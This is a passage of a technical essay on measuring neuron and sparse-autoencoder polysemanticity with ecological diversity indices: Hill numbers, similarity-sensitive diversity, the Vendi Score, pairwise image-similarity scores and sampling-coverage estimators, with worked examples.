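The fraction is the slope of the straight line joining the points on the graph of A at 1 and *q*. The graph never bends downwards, because its second derivative is the variance of ln p₁, …, ln pₙ when each concept is weighted in proportion to p^q. The slope therefore cannot fall as *q* increases, so the Hill number, which decreases as the slope increases, cannot rise. The Hill number stays constant only if the variance is zero, meaning that all the concepts present have equal shares.

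Suppose neuron A divides its response equally between two concepts. Neuron B gives 90 percent of its response to one concept and 1 percent to each of ten others.

| Order *q* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 11 | 3.80 | 1.74 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

B is more than five times as polysemantic as A by plain count, but at order 1 and above it is less polysemantic than A and nearly monosemantic. Which neuron counts as more polysemantic therefore depends on the choice of *q*.

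Ecologists call the graph of the Hill number against *q* a diversity profile. The profile of A is a flat line at 2. The profile of B starts at 11, crosses A's at an order of about 0.87 and levels off towards 1.11. A steep drop at the left end means that many of the concepts have tiny shares. Leinster's example is the great apes, which have eight species, but 99.99 percent of the individuals are human. Their profile is 8 at order 0 and almost exactly 1 at nearly every other order. A profile contains all the information in the shares except which concept has which share, so publishing one also makes it harder to pick an order that suits a conclusion.

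Diversity profiles often cross in real data. Leinster calculated from published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf that the profiles cross in at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. If two profiles don't cross, one community is at least as diverse as the other at every order *q*. Hurlbert was right that communities have no single ranking, but many pairs can still be ranked regardless of *q*.

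For the other pairs, someone has to choose a value of *q*. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, argue that in conservation no value is right or wrong, and that choosing one commits the ecologist to a view of how much rare species matter. With neurons, the choice can depend more on the task. A researcher checking whether a neuron ever responds to some rare trigger needs *q* near 0. Guessing the cause when the neuron fires calls for a high *q*, because the best guess is correct with probability equal to the largest share, which is 0.9 for B and 0.5 for A.

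High orders also depend less on a complete list of concepts. The Arabic latent, for example, has an 81 percent share for Arabic. If the other 19 percent belongs to one concept, the latent's Hill number of order 2 is 1.44, and however many concepts share that 19 percent, it is at most about 1.52. At order 1, the value is 1.63 with one other concept, 3.90 with a hundred equal ones and 6.04 with a thousand. At order 0, it is 2, 101 or 1,001. Order 2 can therefore be estimated closely without identifying the stray responses, but it barely distinguishes one stray concept from a thousand.

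### Why entropy has to be converted

The replication principle holds for Hill numbers of every order *q*. If we pool *k* neurons that have equal total responses and the same shares but no concept in common, the pool contains *k* copies of each share, each divided by *k*. The sum of the shares' *q*th powers is then k × (1/k)^q = k^(1−q) times the sum for a single neuron. Raising this to the power 1/(1 − *q*) multiplies the Hill number by *k*.

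Shannon entropy, by contrast, increases by ln *k* with pooling. Pooling a neuron that has 50 equal concepts with a second such neuron doubles the number of concepts but raises the entropy only 18 percent, from 3.91 to 4.61. For neuron B, the entropy more than doubles, from 0.56 to 1.25. Morrison writes that the pooled entropy of two equal groups is less than double, but this holds only if each group's entropy is above ln 2, or about 0.69. The entropy of traits shaped by many genes is well above this threshold, but that of a nearly monosemantic neuron is not.

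This makes percentage changes in entropy misleading. Leinster, adapting an example of Jost's, imagines a plague that wipes out 90 percent of a million equally common species. The entropy falls by 17 percent. If a community of four equally common species loses one, the entropy falls by 21 percent, even though only 25 percent of the species are lost.

In another of these examples, an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 equal islands, each with a diversity of 4 and no species in common with the others. The diversity of the group would fall from 64 to 32. Using entropy, the company's lawyers can say that 83 percent of the diversity will survive, since ln 32 is 83 percent of ln 64, and the environmentalists' lawyers can use the same calculation to say that the affected islands contain 83 percent of it. Using entropy to report the effect of deleting half the neurons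 in a layer would allow the same contradictory claims.

Hill numbers also multiply when two sets of shares combine independently, which refines Olah and colleagues' count of the connections within a single link. If neuron A feeds into neuron B, and each pair of concepts has a share equal to the product of the two concepts' shares, the link counts as 22 connections at order 0 but 2.47 at order 2, because most of the 22 pairs have very small shares. The concepts of connected neurons in a real network will rarely be independent, so the product is only a first estimate.

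### The uniqueness theorem

Many formulas other than Hill numbers give *n* for *n* equal concepts. Leinster proves that a measure must be a Hill number of some order if it meets six conditions, which read as follows when put in terms of neurons:

- Symmetry: it makes no difference in which order someone lists the concepts.
- Absence-invariance: adding a concept with a share of zero to the list changes nothing.
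- Continuity in positive probabilities: small changes in the shares of concepts that are present cause only small changes in the count.
- Normalisation: a single concept counts as 1.
- Modular monotonicity: if a neuron's concepts form groups with nothing in common, then exchanging one group for another with the same total share and an equal or higher count never lowers the count for the whole neuron.
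- Replication, as above.

The proof starts with *n* equal shares, where normalisation and replication require the count to be *n*. Modular monotonicity then implies that the count for a whole neuron depends only on the size of each group and the count within it. A fixed rule must therefore combine the groups, and Leinster shows that the only rules with the required properties come from the power averages that define Hill numbers.

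The theorem also allows negative orders. At order minus infinity, the Hill number is 1 divided by the smallest share, which would give neuron B a value of 100 although it has only 11 concepts. Requiring that two concepts never count as more than 2 excludes every negative order.

Normalisation is harmless for neurons, since it only sets the unit and gives a monosemantic neuron the value 1. Absence-invariance is useful because two researchers with concept lists of different lengths will get the same value if the extra concepts produce no response. But when a component's activation is almost never exactly zero, nearly every concept has some share of the total activation, so the Hill number of order 0 is roughly the length of the list.

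The continuity condition may be too weak, because it allows order 0, where a share of 0.0001 counts as a full concept and a share of zero counts as none. Activations are noisy measurements, and noise can easily change a share from zero to a small positive value or back. Extending the condition to shares that shrink to zero would leave only the orders above 0.

Modular monotonicity rules out averaging the order 0 and order 2 values as a compromise between counting everything and counting mainly what is common. That average meets the other five conditions. For example, half of a neuron's response might go to car fronts and the other half to animals, with the animal half split 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent among four species. The compromise score is 2.96 for the animal half and 3.82 for the whole neuron. If the animal half is instead split equally among three species, its score rises to 3, but the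 score for the whole neuron drops to 3.5. A measure that behaves like this is hard to defend, so the condition seems reasonable, at least for groups that have nothing in common.

Symmetry is more doubtful, because it makes sense only if all concepts are equally unrelated. Suppose 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, gave 45 percent of its response to cat faces, 10 percent to cat legs and 45 percent to car fronts. Swapping the last two shares would leave a neuron that gives 90 percent of its response to cats. Most people would call the second version less polysemantic, but every Hill number is the same for both because only the order of the shares has changed. Telling them apart requires a version of the formula that accounts for the similarity between concepts.

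Replication causes the same problem. Jost illustrates it by splitting each species into males and females and treating the halves as separate species, which doubles every Hill number. Jost presents this doubling as what intuition demands, but for SAEs it is more a reason for caution. If a larger dictionary split every latent into two narrower ones that were equally active, the layer's Hill numbers would double at every order, although the network had not changed. Choosing a higher order would therefore not help.

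Some ecologists reject replication for a different reason. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, accept that for conservation a hundred equally common species should count as twice as diverse as fifty. But they argue that for questions about a community's stability, it can be better to assume that a sixth species adds more than a five-hundred-and-first, which makes a measure that levels off more suitable. A similar argument can be made for neurons. If a person guesses which of a neuron's equally likely concepts made it fire, going from one concept to two lowers their chance of being right from 100% to 50%, while going from 50 to 51 hardly changes it.

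Hill numbers differ less from the usual levelling-off measures than they seem to, because each of those measures can be calculated from a Hill number. Entropy is the logarithm of the order 1 value, and the probability that two draws differ is 1 minus the inverse of the order 2 value. Each measure therefore ranks neurons from least to most polysemantic in the same order as its Hill number. The choice matters only when comparing how much more polysemantic one neuron is than another, and "twice as many concepts" is then easier to interpret than a difference in entropy.

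### The same formula in genetics

Geneticists arrived at Hill numbers unintentionally in 2026. A trait such as height is polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants contribute to the differences between people, some far more than others. Luke O'Connor and Guy Sella proposed four measures of how polygenic a trait is and estimated them for 36 traits. They found that most traits depend either almost entirely on one variant or on a great many. Morrison then showed that the four measures are the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity, with each variant's fraction of the genetic variation in place of a species' abundance.

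One of Morrison's scenarios has 10,000 variants. 200 contribute 0.05 percent of the variation each, 7,800 contribute 0.01 percent each and 2,000 contribute 0.006 percent each. The Hill numbers are 10,000 at order 0, about 9,051 at order 1, about 7,396 at order 2 and 2,000 at order infinity. Each is smaller than the one before because they are points on one profile, which falls as the order rises when contributions are unequal. This is hard to see in the forms O'Connor and Sella used, which make the measures look unrelated.

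O'Connor and Sella had started from their own list of desirable properties, which led them to a broad family called quasi-arithmetic means. A quasi-arithmetic mean applies a function to each rarity, averages the results and then undoes the function. Every such mean is an effective number as Leinster defines the term, because if *n* variants contribute equally, every rarity is *n*, and so is their average. Morrison's argument that the Hill numbers are the only effective numbers in this family therefore needs correcting. Morrison bases it on the Hill numbers being the only homogeneous members, meaning that multiplying every rarity by ten multiplies the result by ten.

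Homogeneity guarantees replication, since pooling *k* separate copies multiplies every rarity by *k*. O'Connor and Sella's "softmax", a smooth approximation to the order infinity measure, gives *n* for *n* equal shares, as it should, but fails replication. It gives 1.22 for the shares of neuron B and 2.33 for two pooled copies with nothing in common, when replication requires 2.43. Morrison offers homogeneity and Leinster's theorem as two independent arguments for Hill numbers, but both rest largely on how a measure should behave under pooling.

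A genetic variant is a difference at a particular place in the genome, so two laboratories with the same data can start from the same list of variants. Retraining an SAE may produce a different list of concepts, so the parallel with genetics doesn't help us compile that list.

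## Taking similarity between concepts into account

Suppose a neuron divides its response equally among poodles, Labradors and cars. Hill numbers depend only on the shares, so this neuron has a Hill number of 3 at every order, as does a neuron that responds equally to poodles, cars and Arabic script. Hill numbers therefore treat poodles and Labradors as no more alike than poodles and cars. In 2012 Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a family of measures that take similarity into account, and Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* sets out the theory. Besides the shares, these measures require a table of how similar the concepts are to each other.

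### Ordinariness in place of share

The table is a similarity matrix, *Z*. Its entry Zᵢⱼ is the likeness between concepts *i* and *j*, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and every concept has a likeness of 1 to itself. The ordinariness of concept *i* is

(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₙpₙ

This is the average likeness between concept *i* and a random draw from the neuron's response. A concept with a tiny share can still be ordinary if the neuron responds strongly to something similar. The diversity of order *q* is then

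D = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q−1) + … + pₙ(Zp)ₙ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

A Hill number averages the rarities 1/pᵢ, and this formula averages 1/(Zp)ᵢ in the same way. If different concepts have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the result is the Hill number. The value at order 1 is again a limit, equal to e raised to the power −(p₁ ln (Zp)₁ + … + pₙ ln (Zp)ₙ).

If poodles and Labradors have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to cars, each breed has an ordinariness of 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.6, while cars have 1/3. At order 0, the diversity is (1/3)/0.6 + (1/3)/0.6 + 1, or 2.11. At order 2, the average ordinariness is 0.511, and the diversity is its reciprocal, 1.96.

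| Order *q* | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate concepts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Likeness of 0.8 between the breeds | 2.11 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| Both breeds merged into "dog" | 2 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The middle row falls between the values obtained by deciding by hand that the two breeds are one concept or that they are two. It also declines as *q* rises, even though the shares are equal, because a profile that accounts for similarity is flat only when all the concepts are equally ordinary. Here the two breeds are more ordinary than the other concept because they form a cluster with two-thirds of the response.

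The same formula distinguishes the two versions of the InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, which have the same Hill numbers at every order. Suppose the similarity between cat faces and cat legs is 0.8. If 45 percent of the neuron's response is to cat faces, 10 percent to cat legs and 45 percent to car fronts, its diversity at order 2 is 2.05. Swapping the shares of cat legs and car fronts lowers this diversity to 1.35, while the Hill number at order 2 stays at 2.41.

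Accounting for similarity can also change which of two communities is more diverse. Leinster uses counts of six butterfly species at a site in the Ecuadorian rainforest. By Hill numbers, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. If species of the same genus are assigned a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse at most orders. At order 2, including similarity lowers the effective number of species from 3.68 to 2.43 in the canopy and from 3.21 to 2.84 in the understorey. The canopy drops further because three species of one genus make up 72 percent of its butterflies.

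Using Hill numbers to avoid choosing a similarity matrix still amounts to choosing one, in which every pair of different concepts has similarity 0. Leinster proves that this matrix gives a diversity at least as high as any other matrix with similarities between 0 and 1. If some of the concepts are similar, a Hill number overestimates the diversity.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, start from the same kind of matrix but use it differently. They wanted to measure the variety of the images, molecules or texts that a generative model produces, without labels or a reference dataset. For *n* items with similarity matrix *K*, they compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of *K*/*n*. If the likenesses are cosines between vectors of length one, the eigenvalues have a simple meaning. They are the fractions of the vectors' total squared length that lie along a set of perpendicular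 axes, where each axis in turn captures as much of the remaining length as possible. The score is

VS = e^(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

which is the Hill number of order 1 with eigenvalues in place of shares.

For poodles, Labradors and cars, the eigenvalues are 0.6 for what the two breeds share, 0.333 for cars and 0.067 for the contrast between the breeds. The Vendi Score is therefore 2.35, while the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 1 is 2.03. Both measures combine completely dissimilar groups by the same rule, so the difference must come from how they treat the two breeds. If a neuron responds equally to the two breeds and to nothing else, each breed has an ordinariness of 0.9 and the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 1.11. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a Vendi Score of 1.38. The Vendi Score is higher because the contrast between the breeds enters the entropy as if it were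 a concept with a tenth of the response, and entropy gives quite a lot of weight to a share of that size.

The relation is simpler at order 2, where the squared eigenvalues sum to the mean squared similarity over all pairs. The order 2 version of the Vendi Score, one of the extensions in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, is therefore the Leinster–Cobbold diversity with every similarity squared. A similarity of 0.8 then counts as 0.64, and the three-concept neuron scores 2.10 instead of 1.96.

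Friedman and Dieng argue that eigenvalues also capture correlations that average similarity misses. In an example adapted from their toy data, one neuron responds equally to red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and another responds only to red squares and blue circles. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they match in both colour and shape, 0.5 if they match in only one, and 0 otherwise. Each item's ordinariness, or average similarity, is then 0.5 in both neurons, so the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 2 for both at every order. The Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first neuron and 2 for the second. The Vendi Score looks better here because the first neuron responds to more kinds of thing.

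The Vendi Score works only if the similarity matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and a table of human judgements may well have some. Suppose people rate a centaur as 0.8 similar to a horse and 0.8 similar to a person, but see no similarity between a horse and a person. The matrix then has a negative eigenvalue, which has no logarithm, so the Vendi Score is undefined. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 1 is still defined, and equals 1.47 if the three concepts have equal shares. On the other hand, Leinster and Cobbold's formula requires similarities of zero or more, while the Vendi Score accepts negative cosines. However, the Vendi Score gives two concepts with a cosine of −0.8 the same score as two with a cosine of 0.8, and counts two concepts with exactly opposite vectors as one.

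### When a larger dictionary splits a concept

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, latents for poodles, Labradors and terriers might replace a single latent for dogs. This raises a plain count even though the network is the same. Each narrower latent's direction can lie closer to the activations on its own inputs, so the SAE reconstructs those activations better without using more latents at a time.

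If the new latents were identical copies, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity would not change. Suppose *m* copies, each with share *p*/*m*, replace a latent with share *p*. The copies have a similarity of 1 to one another, so together they add *m* × *p*/*m* = *p* to each copy's ordinariness, the same amount the original latent added to its own. Ordinariness therefore stays the same, and the formula's single term p(Zp)^(q−1) becomes *m* terms of (p/m)(Zp)^(q−1), which add up to the same total. The Vendi Score is also unchanged, but richness increases by *m* − 1.

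In practice, splitting a category produces new categories that are nearly the same. Leinster gives the example of three completely dissimilar species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Biologists then reclassify the third as two species with shares of 0.3 each, and the Hill number of order 1 rises from 2.45 to 3.72. If the measure accounts for a similarity of 0.9 between the two new species, the diversity rises only to 2.53.

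Repeated splitting also has a limited effect on the Leinster–Cobbold measure. If *m* equally active latents each have a similarity of *z* to all the others, their diversity is *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*z*), which stays below 1/*z* for any *m*. With a similarity of 0.9, ten latents count as 1.10 concepts and a hundred as 1.11. The Vendi Score is 1.65 for ten and 2.18 for a hundred, and keeps climbing because every extra latent adds another small eigenvalue. These figures are derived for an idealised case, and real dictionaries split unevenly, but they suggest that the Leinster–Cobbold measure is safer for comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

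How much protection it gives depends on the likenesses. The ceiling of 1/*z* is 1.11 concepts for a likeness of 0.9, but 2 for a likeness of 0.5 and 5 for 0.2. Someone has to decide which likeness fits a poodle latent and a Labrador latent. Leinster suggests deciding how many concepts, *d*, an equal mixture of the two should count as, and setting the likeness to 2/*d* − 1. If poodles and Labradors together should count as 1.25 concepts, their likeness is 0.6. A distance can be converted to a likeness with e^(−distance), but the unit of distance is arbitrary, and halving it squares every likeness, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64.

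### Scores built from pairs of inputs

Several interpretability scores already rely on pairwise likeness, though between inputs instead of concepts. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score for networks that process images. They rescale a neuron's activations over a large set of images so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine between the vectors of images *n* and *m*. With aₙ as the rescaled activation, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the neuron:

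MS = (sum of aₙaₘsₙₘ) / (sum of aₙaₘ), over all pairs with *n* ≠ *m*

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. But some latents have a reported score of 1.00, which that formula would give only if every image activated the latent fully.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found that SAE latents generally score higher than the original neurons. They also showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was close to chance when the two neurons' scores were within 0.1 of each other and exceeded 90 percent when the scores were far apart.

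The score is closely related to diversity. If we treat each image as its own species, with a share pₙ equal to its rescaled activation divided by the total, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of pₙZₙₘpₘ over all pairs. That sum is the mean likeness of two images drawn at random in proportion to their shares. The reciprocal of a share-weighted mean likeness is therefore an effective number of concepts, and a mean of 0.5 corresponds to two concepts. This calculation doesn't require a list of concepts, and Leinster recommends estimating diversity from pairs in this way for microbes that nobody has sorted into species.

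The identity is exact only if the two draws can pick the same image, and the MonoSemanticity score excludes such self-pairs. If *w* is the probability of drawing the same image twice, the mean similarity with self-pairs included is *w* + (1 − *w*)MS. When the weight is spread over thousands of images, *w* is negligible. With 30 equally weighted images, *w* is 1/30, so including self-pairs changes the number of concepts from 2 to 1.94 for a score of 0.5, and from infinity to 30 for a score of 0. Excluding self-pairs is reasonable when the images represent a much larger population, in which a repeat would almost never happen.

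Negative cosines are a bigger problem. Pach and colleagues keep them, and their lowest-scoring latent has a score of −0.14, whose reciprocal, −7, is meaningless as a number of concepts. Even when the mean is positive, negative cosines can inflate the count. Two equally weighted images with a cosine of −0.5 have a mean likeness of 0.25 with self-pairs included, so they would count as four concepts. Replacing negative cosines with zero brings this down to two. Replacing each cosine *c* with (1 + *c*)/2 would also remove negative values, but it gives unrelated images a likeness of 0.5, so a neuron that responded to a thousand unrelated things would count as having about two concepts.

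Even without negative cosines, a mean of 0.5 can come from one concept or two. Two unrelated concepts in equal shares give 0.5 if all images of the same concept have a cosine of 1 with each other. A single concept also gives 0.5 if its images vary enough.

Clarity is a similar score that uses only the images that activate a component most. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, proposed it along with a companion measure called Polysemanticity. They crop each image to the part that drives the activation, which reduces the influence of the background. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use adapted versions of both. They take a unit's 30 most activating examples, represent them with CLIP, and define

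Clarity = mean cosine between pairs of examples

Polysemanticity = 1 − cosine between the centres of two clusters of the examples

An equal mixture of two concepts with similarity *c* has a diversity of 2/(1 + *c*), so a Polysemanticity of *P* corresponds to 2/(2 − *P*) concepts. This number cannot exceed 2 unless the cosine between the two cluster centres is negative, so Polysemanticity is a poor way to distinguish a neuron with ten unrelated concepts from one with two. It also doesn't account for the sizes of the clusters, and a few stray images could raise it.

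DUNE divides a neuron into subunits. It groups the neuron's strongest activations by which neurons in the previous layer caused them, and splits the incoming weights so that the subunits' activations add up to the original activation. In DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, this raised average Clarity from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered Polysemanticity from 0.23 to 0.15. By the conversions above, the number of concepts fell from 1.67 to 1.47 using Clarity and from 1.13 to 1.08 using Polysemanticity. Bağcı and colleagues also report a C-Score, which is the MonoSemanticity formula applied to the top 100 images with vectors from the model's own layer. They give its range as 0 to 1, but the formula gives −1 for two images with opposite vectors.

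Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, do without an encoder. They call two images alike if the images activate the same SAE latents. An image's active set, *B*, contains every latent whose activation on that image exceeds the latent's average over the training data. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score of a latent is the mean overlap

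|Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / |Bₙ ∪ Bₘ|

over up to 1,000 random pairs of different images that activate it. The idea is that a latent for bird wings should fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent keeps more varied company.

| Score | Inputs compared | Source of likeness | Self-pairs | Negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity | All, weighted by activation | Separate encoder | Left out | Kept |
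| C-Score | Top 100, weighted by activation | The model's own layer | Left out | Kept |
| Clarity, as Bağcı and colleagues use it | Top 30, equally weighted | CLIP | Not specified | Kept |
| Tversky | Active inputs, equally weighted | Shared SAE latents | Left out | Impossible |

Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three models. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the correlation across latents between their Tversky score and the MonoSemanticity score was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP it fell as low as 0.22. They also measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the latents that mattered most for recognising a class of image. With four latents removed per class, an SAE's average Tversky score predicted the loss better than its average MonoSemanticity score for CLIP, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.65. The Tversky score was a slightly worse predictor than the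 MonoSemanticity score for DINOv3 and a clearly worse one for the third model, BLIP2.

TopK SAEs limited to ten active latents per image had higher Tversky scores than those allowed more, but this may partly result from how the score is calculated. Any two images in the comparison share at least the latent being tested. If each image has ten active latents, the overlap is at least 1/19, but with 64 it can be as low as 1/127. Feature splitting can also lower the score. If a dog latent splits by breed, a photograph of a poodle and one of a Labrador no longer share that latent, so their measured similarity falls even though the images and the network haven't changed.

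### Whose sense of likeness

Pach and colleagues computed their score for the same CLIP neurons with two encoders, DINOv2 and a smaller version of CLIP. The table gives average scores for the last layer and for an SAE with four times as many latents as the layer has neurons. The reciprocals were calculated for this report, and the reciprocal of an average score is only a rough estimate of the average count.

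| Encoder | Neurons | SAE latents | Neurons, as concepts | SAE latents, as concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.23 | 74 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 0.481 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With DINOv2, the neurons appear 17 times as polysemantic as the latents. With CLIP the factor is 1.3.

Much of the disagreement arises because the encoders assign different similarities to two arbitrary photographs. Filus and Pokuciński measured an average cosine between images of 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. A neuron that responded equally to everything would therefore count as about 14 concepts with DINOv3 but only 1.9 with CLIP. The original neurons in the table are probably close to this case. A raw activation is rarely at its minimum, so after rescaling nearly every image has some weight, and the score approaches the average for the whole collection. This would explain why neurons in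 all five CLIP layers average 0.0135 with DINOv2, and why the neurons of another model, SigLIP, average within 0.004 of CLIP's when CLIP is the encoder. The neurons' scores may therefore depend more on the photographs than on the neurons, which makes the comparison with SAE latents less informative than it looks.

If the neurons' score does measure the likeness of unrelated images, one can correct for it by subtracting this baseline *b* from each average and dividing by 1 − *b*. The SAE latents then have a mean likeness of 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, or about 4.6 and 3.7 concepts. These results agree much more closely than the uncorrected scores do. The neurons' mean likeness becomes zero. The reciprocal is useless near zero because a shift in the mean from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the count.

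Text encoders differ in the same way. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six of them on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine of about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Two concepts in equal shares would count as 1.13 concepts if their similarity were 0.763, and as 1.68 if it were 0.189. Yet the six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well. Tacheny therefore fitted an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines to human ratings. This cut the average gap between two encoders' values for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08.

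Such a calibration supplies the missing scale, but the scale is specific to the people who gave the ratings. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the converted values no longer matched the ratings, although the encoders still agreed with one another. Converting each cosine separately can also produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues. For instance, three vectors can have cosines of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.28. If a conversion lowers the 0.28 to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the result is the matrix from the centaur example, for which the Vendi Score is undefined.

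Scores that use different encoders can differ in how they rank representations, as well as in scale. Bağcı and colleagues tested principal components and Semi-NMF, which rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of learned directions. Compared with the original DINOv2 neurons, principal components have a lower C-Score (0.33 against 0.36) but a higher Clarity (0.63 against 0.60). Semi-NMF has a higher C-Score (0.51) but a lower Clarity (0.56). Whether each method is more or less polysemantic than the neurons therefore depends on the score. The encoder may not be the only cause, since the two scores also use different numbers of images and weight them differently.

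Leinster regards such reversals as informative, because a community can become more varied genetically while its members come to look more alike. The right measure of similarity therefore depends on the purpose. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the MonoSemanticity score to a recommender system, and measures similarity with vectors that the system learned from users' behaviour. Two films are then similar if they appeal to the same people, whatever the films are about. A latent that responds to both horror films and heavy metal documentaries could score highly if their audiences overlap.

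Bağcı and colleagues chose vectors from the model under study so that the C-Score would measure only distinctions the model makes. But all the images that strongly activate a neuron have a high value on that neuron's axis, which by itself raises the cosines between their vectors. And if the model does not distinguish two concepts, their vectors coincide and a neuron that responds to both looks monosemantic. An outside encoder would separate the two, but it may also separate things that it makes sense for the network to group. If a neuron detects the written word "bank", an encoder that places loans far from rivers will give the neuron a count of nearly two, whereas a similarity measure based on spelling would give one.

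## Sampling effort and concepts not yet seen

Diversity formulas use a component's shares, which researchers have to estimate from a limited number of inputs. Examining more inputs usually reveals more concepts. Ecologists face the same problem when they study animals' diets. In *Untangling Sampling Bias From Lemur Dietary Specialization*, Vasenina, DeSisto and Mucha (2026) tried to predict how many kinds of plant each lemur species eats. The number of records for a species predicted its known diet better than five of its traits did, including body mass and group size. Similarly, one neuron could look more polysemantic than another only because researchers tested it on more text.

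Assume for now that each draw is an input picked at random from those on which the neuron fires, and that each input contains one concept. A concept with share *p* is absent from *n* draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the average number of concepts found is

(1 − (1 − p₁)^n) + (1 − (1 − p₂)^n) + …

Each term rises with *n*, and the terms for rare concepts take longest to approach 1. Neuron B, from the earlier comparison of Hill numbers, gives 90 percent of its response to one concept and 1 percent to each of ten others. The table shows what a researcher would find on average, with the order 2 value calculated from the average sum of squared shares.

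| Draws | Concepts found (order 0) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 1.23 |

The order 2 value barely changes because the only bias in the sum of squares comes from self-pairs, in which a draw is paired with itself. Two picks with replacement from the same *n* draws are the same draw with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise they match as often as two fresh draws would. The sample's sum of squares therefore averages 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)(p₁² + p₂² + …), and leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias at any sample size.

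The bias at order 2 is small only if there are many more draws than effective concepts. With 1,000 equally common concepts and 1,000 draws, the uncorrected value is about 500. The bias is milder in the lemur data. Vasenina and colleagues counted 2,614 distinct pairings of a lemur species with a plant genus, and extrapolation raised this to between 5,177 and 5,800. The value rose from 1,807 to between 3,008 and 3,258 at order 1, and from 1,084 to between 1,265 and 1,471 at order 2. Removing the self-pairs by the formula above, with about 5,400 records, gives an order-2 value of 1,355. A single neuron with a handful of main concepts is unlikely to need the correction, but a layer with thousands of features may.

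Counting inputs this way estimates shares of firing frequency. To estimate shares of total activation instead, a researcher can pick inputs with probability proportional to their activation and count as before.

### How much is missing

Suppose a researcher labels 50 randomly chosen inputs that activate a neuron and finds eight concepts, which appear 30, 10, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four of them are singletons, meaning that they appear exactly once. Coverage is the fraction of the neuron's total response that belongs to concepts already seen, and the Good–Turing formula estimates it from the number of singletons, f₁:

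coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Here the formula gives 1 − 4/50, or 92 percent. It comes from wartime codebreaking. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the formula for estimating how much a sample lacks by setting aside one draw at a time and checking whether its concept appears among the others. If the draws are independent, the one set aside can be treated as a new draw. Its concept is absent from the rest only if it is a singleton, so the fraction of draws that would have been new is f₁/*n*.

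Strictly, this estimates the missing share for a sample of 49. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, derive the exact correction as a series. For this neuron, the first term changes the estimate only from 8.00 to 7.92 percent. Random error is much larger, about 5 percentage points with these counts. It shrinks as the sample grows, but it may stay large relative to the missing share. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can keep this relative error small for every possible distribution. This matters when searching for a rare trigger, because a sample of 1,000 inputs with no singletons has an estimated coverage of 100 percent, yet it would miss a concept with a share of 0.0001 nine times in ten.

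High coverage does not mean that most concepts have been found. The Chao1 formula estimates the total number from the number of concepts seen, *S*, the singletons and the concepts seen twice, f₂:

Chao1 = *S* + f₁²/(2f₂)

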